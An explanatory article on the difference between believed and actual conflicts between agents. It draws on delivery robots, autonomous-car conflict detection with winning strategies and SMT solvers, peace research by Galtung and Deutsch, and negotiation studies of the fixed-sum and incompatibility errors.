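# Believed and actual conflict between agents: how false beliefs about a partner cause deadlock

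## The difference between a believed and an actual conflict

A believed conflict is a situation that an agent believes is a conflict with another agent. In an actual conflict, the two agents' goals cannot all be achieved together. Often the same situation is both. But sometimes at least one agent is wrong about the other, and so they block each other even though some course of action would satisfy both. Psychologists and peace researchers have described such cases among people and states, and engineers have more recently modelled them for self-driving cars. In all of this work, an agent is anything that has goals and chooses actions to reach them, such as a person, a government or a robot.

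### Two robots and a lift

Suppose a hospital has one lift, which holds one delivery robot at a time. Robot A is carrying medicine for a nurse on the fourth floor and wants the next trip up. Robot B is standing in front of the lift door. A believes that B wants the next trip too, and A's rule is to give way to whoever came first, so it waits for B to go. But B does not want the lift. It is waiting for the nurse, who will come down to load it once the medicine has arrived. This is a deadlock because A waits for B, B waits for the nurse, and the nurse waits for A, so neither robot makes progress.

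B is A's partner, meaning the other agent, whose choices affect whether A reaches its goals. A partner need not be friendly. A strategy is a plan for what an agent does in each situation that may come up. A's strategy is to wait until B has gone. The ground truth is how things really are, including what both robots want and can do.

A's beliefs leave some matters open, such as whether B is going to the second floor or the sixth. A possible world is one complete way things might be that is consistent with A's beliefs. B wants the next trip in every possible world that A considers. The ground truth is not one of these worlds, so A doesn't find the plan that would serve both robots, which is to get into the lift.

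### The test under complete information

To call A's belief false, one needs a definition of conflict that does not depend on what anybody believes. Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning*, offer one for traffic. They start from complete information, meaning that both agents know everything relevant about the situation and about each other. Agents A and B are then in conflict if:

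1. A would reach its goals if B did what A asks;
2. B would reach its goals if A did what B asks;
3. it is impossible to reach the goals of both.

Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues, in *Explain It for Safety* (2025), restate this in terms of control: A could win if it controlled B as well as itself, B could win if it also controlled A, and no strategy achieves both agents' goals. A winning strategy is a plan that achieves a goal whatever happens outside its control. If Φ_A and Φ_B are the two agents' sets of goals, then in an actual conflict one pair of strategies, one for each agent, wins Φ_A and another pair wins Φ_B, but no pair wins the union Φ_A ∪ Φ_B. A pair that did would be a joint solution.

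The requirement that each agent could succeed with help excludes cases where success is impossible. For example, if the lift is broken, A fails whatever B does. Galtung's *Theories of conflict* calls this frustration, where there are too few resources to reach a single goal. A conflict must involve at least two goals that cannot all be achieved with the available resources.

Apply the test to the lift. With the ground truth as input, B only has to stay where it is for A to succeed, and A only has to deliver the medicine for B to succeed. A single ride does both, so a joint solution exists and there is no actual conflict. With A's beliefs as input, two robots want one place on one trip, and the test gives the opposite answer. (For agents with incomplete information, Damm and colleagues define conflict from the agent's own point of view, over its possible worlds.)

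The result depends heavily on how one states the goals. If A only had to deliver the medicine before noon, the robots could ride one after the other, and A would not have believed there was a conflict, even with its mistake about B. The test's three conditions also do not imply Schwammberger and colleagues' further claim that an agent in conflict cannot decide independently and needs the other's help, though the claim fits their traffic cases. For example, two robots that both have the goal of taking the next trip meet all three conditions even when A is already inside the lift and can ride whatever B does.

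### Four combinations

A conflict may exist or not, and an agent may believe in one or not.

| | An actual conflict exists | No actual conflict exists |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent believes in a conflict** | Both robots want the next trip, and both know it. | A thinks B wants the next trip, but B is waiting for the nurse. |
| **No agent believes in a conflict** | Both robots plan to use the only charging point at midnight, and neither knows of the other's plan. | A rides up while B charges in the basement, and each knows that the other is not in its way. |

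Damm and colleagues give a road example of a conflict that is both believed and actual. Car A is heading for an obstacle in its lane and wants to move left immediately. Car B is coming up fast from behind in the left lane and wants to keep its speed. Both want above all to avoid a collision. They cannot achieve all these goals, however much information they exchange, so one of them has to give up a goal. A gives up the immediate lane change because B is in the fast lane.

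When A is wrong about B, the conflict may be only apparent, meaning that A believes there is a conflict, but there is none. Usage varies. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a blog post by researchers who build on the traffic model, contrasts "actual" conflicts with "believed" ones, which it describes as tension that comes from what one agent thinks about the other. It is safer to use "believed" for both correct and mistaken beliefs, since the agent cannot tell which it has, and to keep "apparent" for the mistaken ones.

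The conflict over the charging point is the one that nobody notices, since it has no effect until midnight. If the robots compare their schedules in the afternoon, they will correctly believe that they have a conflict. Better information can therefore reveal an actual conflict as well as dispel a false belief in one.

Agents can also differ in whether they believe there is a conflict. In the lift case, only A believes there is one. B doesn't know that anything is wrong, so it has no reason to tell A that the lift is free.

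### What is missing from an apparent conflict

An apparent conflict can still cause a real deadlock. In the lift case, both robots are standing still, the medicine is late and the nurse is waiting, even though the robots' goals are compatible. Resolving an actual conflict would require somebody to go without something, but here A only has to give up a belief.

Many writers would simply call the lift case a conflict. Macmillan's *Elements of Conflict*, part of a psychology textbook, defines conflict as "a perceived incompatibility of actions, goals, or ideas", and A perceives one. The social psychologist Morton Deutsch held that a conflict exists whenever incompatible activities occur, in his 1969 article "Conflicts: Productive and Destructive", reprinted in Shanava's Georgian reader on conflict management, *კონფლიქტების მართვა*. He reserved "competition" for opposed goals and said that people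 can be in conflict without it. These definitions are reasonable for a psychologist, who wants to explain what the parties feel and do, but they do not by themselves separate the deadlocks that could end without anyone losing anything from those that could not.

A believed conflict can also become an actual one. Suppose A reports B as an obstruction, and B's operator, annoyed, reserves the next trip for B. Both robots now need the same place. Deutsch's 1969 article describes the same process among people, in which a destructive conflict tends to expand and often continues after its original causes have become irrelevant or forgotten.

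A separate question is how many deadlocks involve only an apparent conflict. The political scientist R. J. Rummel thought that writers on misperception had overrated its importance. His 1977 chapter *Misperception, Cognitive Dissonance, Righteousness, And Conflict* gives the examples of a mugger and a victim, and a food rioter and a guard, who understand each other but want opposed things. He argued that the foreign policy elites of the United States and the Soviet Union had also judged their antagonistic interests accurately until shortly before he wrote. Rummel offered these as illustrations and did not count cases, but they show that a deadlock is not evidence of a misunderstanding. The anthropologist Kevin Avruch, in an essay in Shanava's reader, doubts that even most conflicts come down to faulty communication or interpretation, and thinks the mix of objective and subjective causes has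 to be determined case by case.

### Beliefs about the partner and beliefs about the world

In the lift example, A is right about everything physical: the lift works, it holds one robot, and B is standing at the door. A is wrong only about what B wants. An agent can also falsely believe there is a conflict while understanding its partner perfectly.

Schwammberger and colleagues describe a conflict that is believed but not actual. Car A meets a sudden obstacle and wants to swerve into the oncoming lane, where car B is approaching. B could make room by moving towards the edge of the road, but it wants to stay safe and keep its speed, and it believes that the edge is slippery. If the edge were slippery, the two cars would be in actual conflict. The edge is not slippery, so B could move over and both cars could achieve all their goals. B understands what A wants and is about to do, but it is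 wrong about the road.

In an example from his 1969 article, Deutsch and his wife disagree about whether calamine lotion or caladryl is better for their son's mosquito bites. They want the same thing and know it, so their disagreement is only about medicine, and a pharmacist could settle it.

False beliefs about the partner are harder to deal with. They may concern what the partner wants, believes or will do, which no sensor measures directly. Radar can measure a car's present speed, for example, but not its intention to brake. The partner can say what it intends, but it may have a motive to mislead. It can also react to how it is treated. A dry road stays dry even if B believes it is slippery, but an agent treated with suspicion may become less willing to help, which makes the suspicion true.

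### Galtung's triangle and Deutsch's types

The traffic model takes its outline from the conflict triangle of Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist and a founder of peace research. Damm and colleagues cite a 1969 paper of his for the triangle and give its corners as opposing actions, incompatible goals and inconsistent beliefs. In the version that AIhub shows, a horizontal line separates the actions above it, which are manifest, from the goals and beliefs below it, which are latent. Somebody watching the lift sees only the actions, in this case two motionless robots, and would see the same if both wanted the next trip.

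Galtung's own labels differ somewhat. An article on the website of TRANSCEND, the peace network that he founded, gives the corners as assumptions, behaviour and contradiction, and warns that the definition shifts from one of his writings to another. In *Theories of conflict*, which he wrote mainly in the early 1970s, the core of the definition is almost geometrical. Imagine a space in which each point is one combination of how far each actor gets with each goal. The acceptability region contains the points that all the actors would accept. The compatibility region contains the points that can come about. A conflict exists when the two regions do not overlap:

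acceptable ∩ compatible = ∅

This is close to the requirement that no joint solution exists, and it shows where the two kinds of error enter. Robot A underestimates the acceptability region because it thinks B would accept only the next trip. The car that thinks the edge may be slippery underestimates the compatibility region. But neither region includes what the partner will do, so two agents may both know of an outcome that suits them and still hold back because each doubts that the other will do its part.

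Galtung's table of "objective" and "subjective" conflict is similar but not identical to the four combinations above. He locates objective conflict in an unequal social structure, whether or not anyone is aware of it. He calls the unnoticed kind false consciousness, and his example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, who comes to see her situation only late. His merely subjective conflict is a real clash of values between equals, so the table leaves out two parties who mistakenly believe they are in conflict.

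Deutsch's 1969 article allows for conflicts that are only believed to exist: "I may perceive an incompatibility where there is none". In his example, his wife's clothes and his own files might both fit into the closets, although neither spouse believed it. Deutsch (1973), in *Resolution of Conflict*, then set out a typology of conflict. *Morton's Resolution Model*, a summary of the book on the dispute-resolution website ADR Times, lists six types, the first of which is given as "vertical" but should read "veridical" (true to the facts). The 1969 article already contains a case that fits each type.

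| Type | Meaning | Case from 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Veridical | One side can win only if the other loses. | Two starving men in a lifeboat have food for one. |
| Contingent | The conflict would end if the parties saw that some circumstance could change. | Clothes and files both fit once a few little-used shelves are out. |
| Displaced | The parties argue about something other than the real issue. | Two brothers fight over a television programme, and really over their share of the family's rewards. |
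| Misattributed | The wrong parties are in dispute. | Deutsch blames his son for things that his wife put in the closet. |
| Latent | The parties have not recognised the conflict. | The closet is cramped, and Deutsch does not know that his wife's things are the reason. |
| False | There is no real disagreement. | Clothes and files fit as things are. |

By the three-part test, the contingent closet is an apparent conflict, like the false one, provided that taking out shelves counts as something the couple can do. In both cases, the mistake is about the closet. The lift case is also a false conflict, but there A is mistaken about its partner.

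According to ADR Times, false conflicts are uncommon because they usually rest on a misunderstanding that the parties soon clear up, though they can become actual disputes if nobody corrects them. This is plausible for a couple who talk every day, but less plausible once the parties see themselves as rivals. According to Deutsch's 1969 article, competing parties leave communication channels unused or use them to mislead, and put little confidence in what they hear directly from the other side. He added that violated trust turns into suspicion more readily than disproved suspicion turns into trust.

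## How to test whether an agent believes it is in conflict

The three-part test for an actual conflict requires the ground truth, which no agent has. A car on a motorway has only its sensor readings and its guesses about the other drivers. Damm and colleagues therefore also define a "believed possible conflict", which depends only on one agent's beliefs, and give a procedure that a computer can use to check for one.

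### The definition in words

Suppose A works out the most it could achieve if B did whatever A wanted. Several plans may achieve this much, each with a part for A and a part for B. But B has its own goals and may not play the part A has in mind. A therefore checks each plan by keeping its own part and replacing B's part with something B might do for its own goals. If the combination fails in any world A considers possible, A can't rely on the plan. If every plan fails this way, A believes it is in a possible conflict with B.

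A may be unable to reach all its goals together, so it gives each combination of goals a numerical value. The most that A could achieve, called its best attainable goals, is the highest-valued combination that some plan, with B's help, achieves in all of A's possible worlds.

A plan also counts as failing if it achieves A's goals but not B's. So a robot already inside the lift believes it is in conflict if B wants the same trip, even though it could leave without B.

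### The definition in symbols

Let 𝓜_A be the set of A's possible worlds, and let Φ_A and Φ_B now stand for the best attainable goals of A and B, as A sees them. A joint strategy is a pair with one strategy for each agent. A prime marks the part that one agent hopes the other will play, so in (δ_A, δ′_B) A plays δ_A and hopes that B will play δ′_B. Δ_A is the set of pairs that win Φ_A in every world in 𝓜_A, and Δ_B(M) is the set of pairs that win Φ_B in the single world M. A believes that it is in a possible conflict with B if:

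for every (δ_A, δ′_B) in Δ_A, there are a world M in 𝓜_A and a pair (δ′_A, δ_B) in Δ_B(M) such that (δ_A, δ_B) does not win Φ_A ∪ Φ_B in M.

The last pair, (δ_A, δ_B), has no primes because each agent plays its own part and neither gets the help it hoped for. A's plans have to work in all of its possible worlds because A doesn't know which one is real when it acts. B's plans only have to work in one, since B may know more than A does. For example, B usually knows its own speed.

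### The detection procedure

The algorithm of Damm and colleagues follows the definition closely:

1. A collects its evidence and labels each item with its source, for example "radar: car B is fast".
2. A sorts the evidence into the largest groups that contain no contradiction, and builds the possible worlds that fit each group.
3. A lists the joint strategies that achieve its best attainable goals in all these worlds, assuming that B helps. This is Δ_A.
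4. For each world, A lists the joint strategies that would achieve B's believed goals there, assuming that A helps. This is Δ_B(M).
5. A combines its own part of each strategy in Δ_A with B's part of each strategy in Δ_B(M). If any combination misses a goal, A discards that strategy and records the evidence behind the failure.

If any strategy is left at the end, A can follow it. Otherwise, A believes it is in conflict, and a four-step attempt to resolve the conflict by exchanging information starts from the recorded evidence.

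The sorting in step 2 is necessary because sensor readings can contradict each other. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so A can't put "B is fast" and "B is slow" into one description of the road and reason from it. Instead, A keeps two descriptions and looks for a plan that works under both. A accepts or rejects each item of evidence as a whole, so it can later drop everything that came from the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) without revising the rest.

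### A case with two possible worlds

The details of a suitable case are in a longer preprint of the same work, Damm, Fränzle and colleagues (2019), *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution*. Car A again has an obstacle ahead, and car B is again coming up in the left lane. But this time A's radar reading is that B is fast, and its lidar reading is that B is slow. A has four goals:

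- to avoid a collision for the next ten time steps;
- to change lane within five steps;
- to change ahead of B within three steps, unless B is fast throughout those three steps;
- not to change during the next three steps if B is fast throughout them.

All four goals together are worth 6 to A. Avoiding a collision is worth 1 by itself, and any combination without it is worth nothing.

To keep the lists short enough to check by hand, suppose each car fixes its plan at the start. Suppose also that A believes B wants to avoid a collision and keep its current speed, whatever that is. A then has three plans to consider.

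| A's plan | Help that A would need from B | If B stays fast | If B stays slow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: change ahead of B within three steps | B drives slowly | Fails, because A moves in front of a fast car | Succeeds | On the list, then discarded |
| Late: wait three steps, then change | B is fast for all three steps | Succeeds | Fails, because A changes too late | Not on the list |
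| Stay in lane | No help would be enough | Fails, because A never changes lane | Fails, for the same reason | Not on the list |

The early plan gets onto A's list because B could make it work in both worlds, by braking if it is fast and by staying slow if it is slow. The late plan doesn't get onto the list because it needs B to be fast for all three steps. A slow B can't do that, since the model's speeds are slow, medium and fast, and a car moves up only one at a time. A then tests the early plan against what B would do for its own goals. If B is fast, it stays fast, and A would pull out in front of it. A therefore discards the early plan and, with no plans left, believes it is in conflict with B.

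If A knew B's speed, it would see no conflict. If it knew that B was fast, the list would include the late plan, which would succeed as long as B stayed fast. If it knew that B was slow, the early plan would succeed. A sees a conflict because it doesn't know B's speed and no single plan works for both speeds.

In the preprint's own version, A believes only that B wants to avoid a collision, so B may choose any speed. This makes A's problem harder, because a fast B might still brake. A therefore needs to know more than B's present speed, so Damm and colleagues let B tell A how fast it will go in each of the next three steps. A cannot wait to see whether B is fast throughout, because that is settled only in the third step, and by then A must already have changed lane if it is to change ahead of B.

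### How a solver does the same work

Damm and colleagues wrote a program that does these checks with Yices, an SMT solver. An SMT solver takes a logical formula and either finds values for its variables that make it true, in which case the formula is satisfiable, or shows that no such values exist.

The program has a separate copy of each variable for each moment, such as B's speed at step 1 and B's speed at step 2. Rules connect the copies. For example, if B is slow at step 1 and accelerates, then it has medium speed at step 2. Let ψ_δ be the formula that is true of exactly those courses of events in which the cars follow the joint strategy δ. The program then gives the solver the formula

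ψ_δ ∧ ¬Φ

which means "the cars follow the plan, and the goals Φ fail". If the formula is unsatisfiable, nothing that the model allows can make the plan fail, so δ is a winning strategy. If it is satisfiable, the solver's values describe a way in which the plan fails. For the early plan combined with a B that keeps its speed, the solver would return a course of events in which B is fast at each of the three steps and A changes lane at, say, the second. If A drops the radar reading, only the world with a slow B remains, and the same formula has no solution.

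The solver can also sort the evidence by putting two readings in the same group if they can both be true at once. "B is fast" and "B is slow" can't both be true at the same moment, so they belong in different groups. When a formula is unsatisfiable, the program can look for a small set of statements that contradict each other and use their labels to identify the sensors involved.

### Believed conflict without a false belief

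In the two-world case, A has made no mistake. Suppose B really is fast. A considered this possible and was right not to rule out the alternative while its sensors disagreed. So uncertainty alone can produce a believed conflict. A has to acquire a belief here, whereas in the lift case it had to give one up because the ground truth was not among its possible worlds.

A can believe it is in conflict even when it knows all the facts and both agents' goals. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, each wanting to get past. They pass safely if both keep to their right or both keep to their left, and otherwise they collide. Both solutions are on A's list and on B's, but A doesn't know which one B will choose. A discards both of its plans, keeping right and keeping left, because each fails if B chooses the other solution. The word "possible" in the definition's name matters here because A believes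 only that B might do something that spoils its plan.

The definition is also strict because it considers only A's best attainable goals. In the highway case, the late plan would achieve three of A's four goals even if B were slow, provided that A could still change lanes safely. Damm and colleagues rank those three goals just below all four. A therefore counts as believing it is in conflict even though it would lose at most a preference about who goes first. A positive result doesn't mean that A is in danger or has no sensible option.

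### One-sided conflicts and unknown goals

The definition refers only to one agent's possible worlds, so the two agents can get different results. Suppose B knows from its speedometer that it is fast, and assumes that A means to stay in its lane. B's plan of keeping its speed succeeds in every case it considers possible, so B believes there is no conflict. A, with its two sensor readings, believes there is a conflict. To find out whether both agents believe they are in conflict, one has to run the procedure for each of them.

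The result also depends on what A believes about B's goals. If A knows none of them, any behaviour might serve B, so A's plan has to work whatever B does. The same is true if A believes that B can't achieve any of its goals. Damm and colleagues give the example of two cars driving side by side, where A wants only to avoid a collision. As long as A believes that B wants this too, A sees no conflict, because B won't steer into A. But if there is a broken-down car in front of B and B can no longer avoid a collision, A has to assume that B may do anything, including swerving into A's lane, and so A believes it is in conflict.

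This rule can be too cautious. A driver who can't avoid a crash will usually still brake. If A assumed that B also had the goal of hitting the obstacle as slowly as possible, A could rule out many of the actions it now has to prepare for. The less A knows about what B wants, the more conflicts A will believe exist, even if B is harmless.

### Was the conflict real?

Applying the complete-information test to the ground truth shows whether a believed conflict is also an actual one. In the case where B is fast and wants to keep its speed, A waits for it to pass and then changes lane, and both cars achieve all their goals. A joint solution exists, so the conflict was only apparent.

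If both tests are positive, the conflict is both believed and actual. When both agents' beliefs are complete and correct, the believed-conflict test never misses an actual conflict. In an actual conflict, each agent could reach its goals with help, but no pair of strategies achieves the goals of both, so every combination that A tries must fail. The test can also be positive when there is no actual conflict, as the robots in the corridor show.

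A negative result from both tests does not guarantee that A will act safely. Suppose A trusts its lidar and ignores its radar. It then considers only worlds in which B is slow, so the early plan passes every check and A believes there is no conflict. There is also no actual conflict, because waiting would have satisfied both cars. But B is fast, and A pulls out in front of it. Schwammberger and colleagues count a conflict as resolved for A once A knows which strategy to choose, so a false belief can resolve a conflict by their standard.

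*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025), the paper that the AIhub post summarises, states the rule in a footnote: "In a believed but not actual conflict, a joint solution exists." This is right if both agents could reach their goals with help, as Damm and colleagues assume throughout, but it can be wrong otherwise. If two robots both want the next trip in a lift, and neither knows that the lift has broken down, their conflict is believed but not actual, yet no joint solution exists.

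Designers can run the complete-information test in a simulation, where they set both the facts and the agent's beliefs, but an agent can't run it on itself. Rakow and colleagues propose searching such models for conflicts, either from the vehicle's perspective or from the true state of the system. After an incident, investigators depend on logs. If a cyclist complains that a car passed too closely, the problem may have been spray from a wet road, which investigators may not discover if the car recorded only distance and speed.

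The same paper describes a conflict that is actual but not believed. A prototype car has two goals, to save time and to avoid causing discomfort to cyclists. It overtakes them closely and can't detect that this makes them uncomfortable. Rakow and colleagues suggest improving the car's perception, forbidding close overtaking, or giving less weight to saving time, and hold that any one of these can dissolve the conflict. It is doubtful that better perception can. If the car could give cyclists more room without losing time, a joint solution already existed and there was never an actual conflict. If it couldn't, better sensors would only let it detect the conflict, and it would still have to compromise on one of its goals.

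### Winning and dominant strategies

Rakow and colleagues attribute their notion of conflict to Damm and colleagues but word it differently. The 2019 definition by Damm and colleagues is based on winning strategies and depends on whether A's plan still wins when B pursues its own goals. Rakow and colleagues say a conflict arises when agents, given their beliefs, "cannot identify a dominant strategy", meaning one that does better than all alternatives at satisfying the goals. The abstract of an earlier conference paper, *Why we Need a Notion of Conflict for Autonomous Traffic Agents* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2024), has a simpler version, in which no choice promises to achieve all of an agent's goals.

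A strategy is usually called dominant if it succeeds in every situation in which some other strategy would have succeeded. *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness* (Finkbeiner and Passing, 2022) states this definition formally. A dominant strategy need not be a winning one, because it may fail where no strategy could have worked. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) reports, from work by Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, that every winning strategy is dominant and that if a winning strategy exists, all dominant ones win too. An agent without a dominant strategy therefore has no winning strategy, though an agent may have a dominant strategy even when no winning one exists.

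The two wordings agree in the two-world highway case. The early plan works only if B is slow and the late plan only if B is fast, so neither is dominant. The wordings differ when robot B is parked in a doorway and wants to stay there, while A wants to get through. A's plan to go as soon as the doorway is clear is dominant, because if B never moves, no other plan would work either. There is therefore no conflict under the 2025 wording, but there is under the 2019 wording, because A's plan depends on help that B doesn't want to give.

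Finkbeiner and Passing give an example that is even more relevant to deadlock. Two computer processes must each send a message, and the task succeeds only if both do. Waiting for the other's message before sending one's own is a dominant strategy, because if the other message arrives, the process replies and the task succeeds, and if it never arrives, the task fails anyway. But if both processes follow this strategy, neither ever sends anything, even though a joint solution exists.

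The 2019 procedure handles this better. Suppose each process can either send at once or wait for the other. Waiting fails if the other process also waits, so the procedure discards it. Sending at once succeeds in both cases, so the procedure keeps it on the list, and a process that follows the list will send. The type of strategy (winning, dominant or a similar kind) affects which situations count as conflicts, and the winning version is better for deadlocks because waiting is often a dominant strategy. Damm and colleagues, however, regard the types as exchangeable, because the key point for them is that an agent needs the other's help.

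### Limits of the model

The evidence that the procedure works is thin. Damm and colleagues tried it on variations of a toy example, a two-lane highway on which two cars hop from one position to the next. They report no success rates or running times, and they say the algorithm is meant to illustrate the idea, not to be efficient. Even in this small model, a car has six possible actions at each step, since it can change lane or not and can speed up, slow down or keep its speed. Over five steps this gives 6⁵ = 7,776 fixed plans for each car and about 60 million pairs, without counting plans that react to what the other car does. In general, constructing winning or dominant strategies for goals of this kind is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow as fast as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem.

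The model also has only two agents. A third car is part of the environment, and A assumes that the environment may do whatever is worst for it, so A must allow for even a harmless lorry in the next lane trying to block it. The analysis covers a single moment, and Damm and colleagues explicitly leave out deadlocks in which A can't answer B's request until B replies and B can't reply until A answers.

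The 2019 study's model includes the ground truth as one special world, but the study doesn't compare the agents' beliefs with it, so it doesn't estimate how many believed conflicts are only apparent. The study also leaves out beliefs about beliefs. A assumes that B takes one of A's own possible worlds to be the real one, so A can't represent B as having overlooked an obstacle A sees clearly.

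## False beliefs about what the partner wants

In the model of Damm and colleagues, an agent that knows nothing about its partner's goals has to prepare for anything the partner might do. People usually start with some belief about those goals. Thompson and Hastie found in *Social perception in negotiation* (1990) that most negotiators begin by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Robot A made a similar mistake at the lift when it assumed that B wanted the same trip. Researchers distinguish two such errors, and each keeps the agents from seeing a different kind of joint solution.

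### The fixed-sum and incompatibility errors

Suppose an employee and a company are negotiating the terms of a new job. She wants a late start date and few weekend shifts, and the company wants the opposite. But the company needs somebody soon and can easily find other people to work weekends, while she cares little about the start date and a lot about her weekends. Both would gain if she started early and the company gave up the weekend shifts.

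She makes the fixed-sum error if she assumes that the company wants the opposite of what she wants on every issue and cares about each issue exactly as much as she does. One side would then lose every point the other gained, so their total would never change. Some writers, including Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, call this the fixed-pie error. She is right that the company wants an early start, but she misjudges how much it matters to the company, so she doesn't see the trade.

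*They saw a negotiation*, an article on how bystanders judge negotiations, defines the incompatibility error as the belief that a partner's interests are opposed to one's own when they are completely compatible. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003), a negotiation newsletter article, gives an example in which a company wants its staff to have more training so that they can do more kinds of work, and the staff want it for job security. An employee may still reason that management probably won't want to pay for training, and settle for less than both sides would like.

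People can make the incompatibility error about one issue and still be right that they are in conflict overall. *Most Common Pie-Expanding Errors*, a passage from the textbook *The Mind and Heart of the Negotiator*, describes the Cuban Missile Crisis as a false conflict because the United States didn't know that the Soviet Union also wanted to restrain the Cubans from provocative behaviour and limit China's part in events. But the two governments did want opposite things about the missiles.

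### A points table

Experimenters commonly give each side a private sheet listing how many points each option is worth to that side. The last column of the table below shows how many points an employee who makes both errors would think each option is worth to the company.

| Issue | Option | Employee's points | Company's points | Company's points as she imagines them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
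| | 5 days | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | 10 days | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Start date | 1 March | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| | 1 April | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| | 1 May | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Weekend shifts per month | Four | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| | Two | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| | None | 60 | 0 | 0 |

If the two sides split the difference on everything, each gets 50 points. The next table compares this compromise with three agreements that are better for both.

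| Agreement | Employee | Company | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days, 1 April, two weekend shifts | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 days, 1 April, two weekend shifts | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 5 days, 1 March, no weekend shifts | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| 10 days, 1 March, no weekend shifts | 80 | 80 | 160 |

The employee and the company each lose 10 points by splitting the difference on training. They each miss out on another 20 by not trading concessions on the start date and weekend shifts. If the employee moved her start from April to March, she would give up 10 points and the company would gain 30. If the company dropped the last two weekend shifts, it would give up 10 points and she would gain 30.

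She has no reason to propose this trade if she believes the figures in the last column. She thinks the company would gain only 10 points from the early start and lose 30 by giving up the weekends, so the offer looks to her like a demand that the company accept a 20-point loss.

*Conflict Strength* (Majer, Schweinsberg and colleagues, 2022), a paper on how to compare negotiation experiments, uses the middle option on every issue as its benchmark because that is the obvious compromise for people who see only their own points. It notes that when the parties' interests are entirely opposed, the most one party could get is exactly twice what this compromise gives it. The employee imagines such a negotiation, in which she could get at most 100 points and the compromise gives her 50. In fact, she and the company can each get 80.

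Whether the errors cause a deadlock or only a poor contract depends on how much each side insists on. If both would accept 50 points, they sign the compromise and never find out what they have missed. If neither will accept less than 75, the employee concludes that their goals are incompatible, because she believes that the two sides' points add up to 100 in every contract. The conflict is only apparent, since the last agreement in the table satisfies both.

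She would go on believing in the conflict until she had corrected both of her errors. If she learned only that the company also wants training, she would think the best contract was worth 120 points in total. If she learned only how much the company cares about the date and the weekends, she would think it was worth 140. Both totals are below the 150 that the two sides need between them.

### Rejecting whatever the partner accepts

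The fixed-sum assumption also affects how people judge offers. Bazerman quotes Floyd Spence, a US congressman, on a proposed nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union. Spence reasoned that the Russians would accept only a treaty that was in their interest, and that such a treaty couldn't be in America's. Anybody who reasons this way will reject every offer the partner is willing to make, however good, so exchanging proposals can't end the deadlock.

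Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger tested a milder form of this in a 1990 study that Bazerman describes. They asked people how an arms reduction proposal would affect the two superpowers. Of the people who heard that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union and 28% thought it favoured both sides equally. When the interviewer implied that President Reagan had proposed it, 27% thought it favoured the Soviet Union and 45% thought it favoured both equally.

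Some of this difference is reasonable. Governments usually propose what suits them, so knowing who made a proposal is evidence about who benefits. But concluding that the other side loses requires assuming a fixed sum, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

### How often people make the errors

Thompson and Hastie ran two studies that compared what negotiators believed about the other side with how well they did. Most negotiators began by expecting completely opposed interests. Many learned during the talks that both sides could gain, mostly within the first few minutes. Negotiators with a more accurate view of the other side's interests did better, and those who learned early did better than those who learned late. But a substantial number never noticed that some of their interests were completely compatible with the other side's, and reached worse agreements.

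The two errors appeared to be unrelated. This is surprising, because an employee who assumed a fixed sum on every issue would also be wrong about training. Perhaps people guess what the partner wants on each issue separately, without a general theory of the partner. If so, somebody who has just discovered a good trade may still be wrong about an issue on which there is nothing to trade.

In a book chapter from the same year, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie used numerical estimates, rating scales and the comments of people who thought aloud while negotiating. All three measures indicated that negotiators start with the fixed-sum assumption. Errors that emerged during the first five minutes of the talks predicted people's results, but errors they held beforehand were unrelated to them.

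This finding suggests that a false belief does little damage if people drop it quickly. Timing might matter because a trade needs two open issues. An employee who has already agreed to start on 1 March, for example, can no longer offer that date in exchange for free weekends. But the finding is a correlation, and it may arise because skilled negotiators both learn faster and bargain better.

Bazerman gives a rate for the incompatibility error from a simulation by Leigh Thompson, in which pairs negotiated over eight issues and both sides had the same preference on two of them. 39% of the pairs failed to agree on the shared preference for at least one of those two issues. Bazerman does not name the study or say how many pairs took part, so the figure is only a rough indication. It is also a percentage of pairs, so the share of compatible issues missed could be anywhere from 19.5%, if each of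 these pairs missed one, to 39%, if each missed both.

The evidence for the error itself goes well beyond this one simulation. In *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, Thompson and Hrebec (1996) combined the results of 32 experiments in a meta-analysis to look for what they call the lose-lose effect, in which people misjudge each other's interests and reach an agreement that neglects the interests they share. In the job example, any contract with fewer than ten days of training is a lose-lose agreement. Thompson and Hrebec concluded that such agreements are pervasive.

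Conversations often contain the clues people need to see that their interests are compatible. In the first experiment of *They saw a negotiation*, observers who favoured neither side were more likely to detect compatible interests than the negotiators themselves. In the second and third experiments, greater involvement made neutral observers more accurate but partisan observers less accurate. So paying closer attention seems to help only people who have not taken a side.

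Negotiating in a team may also help people judge what the other side wants. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, compared individuals with teams and found that joint profit was higher when at least one side was a team. The parties also exchanged more information and judged each other's interests more accurately. Teams found more trades and more compatible interests than individuals did. However, teams of friends judged less accurately than teams of non-friends.

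It is less clear how much of this applies to negotiations outside the laboratory. Majer and colleagues warn that some findings may hold only for tasks with a particular balance between reasons to cooperate and reasons to compete, and describe compatible issues as the rarest type in such tasks. The experimenter also decides in advance that a shared interest exists, so the results indicate how easily people overlook one, but not how many real disputes contain one. The points on the sheets are also arbitrary, whereas a real employee might know from experience that companies like to train their staff.

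### Settling for less despite knowing better

Thompson and Hrebec found that people sometimes settle for an outcome that is worse for both even when they realise that their interests are compatible, so false beliefs are not the whole cause of lose-lose agreements.

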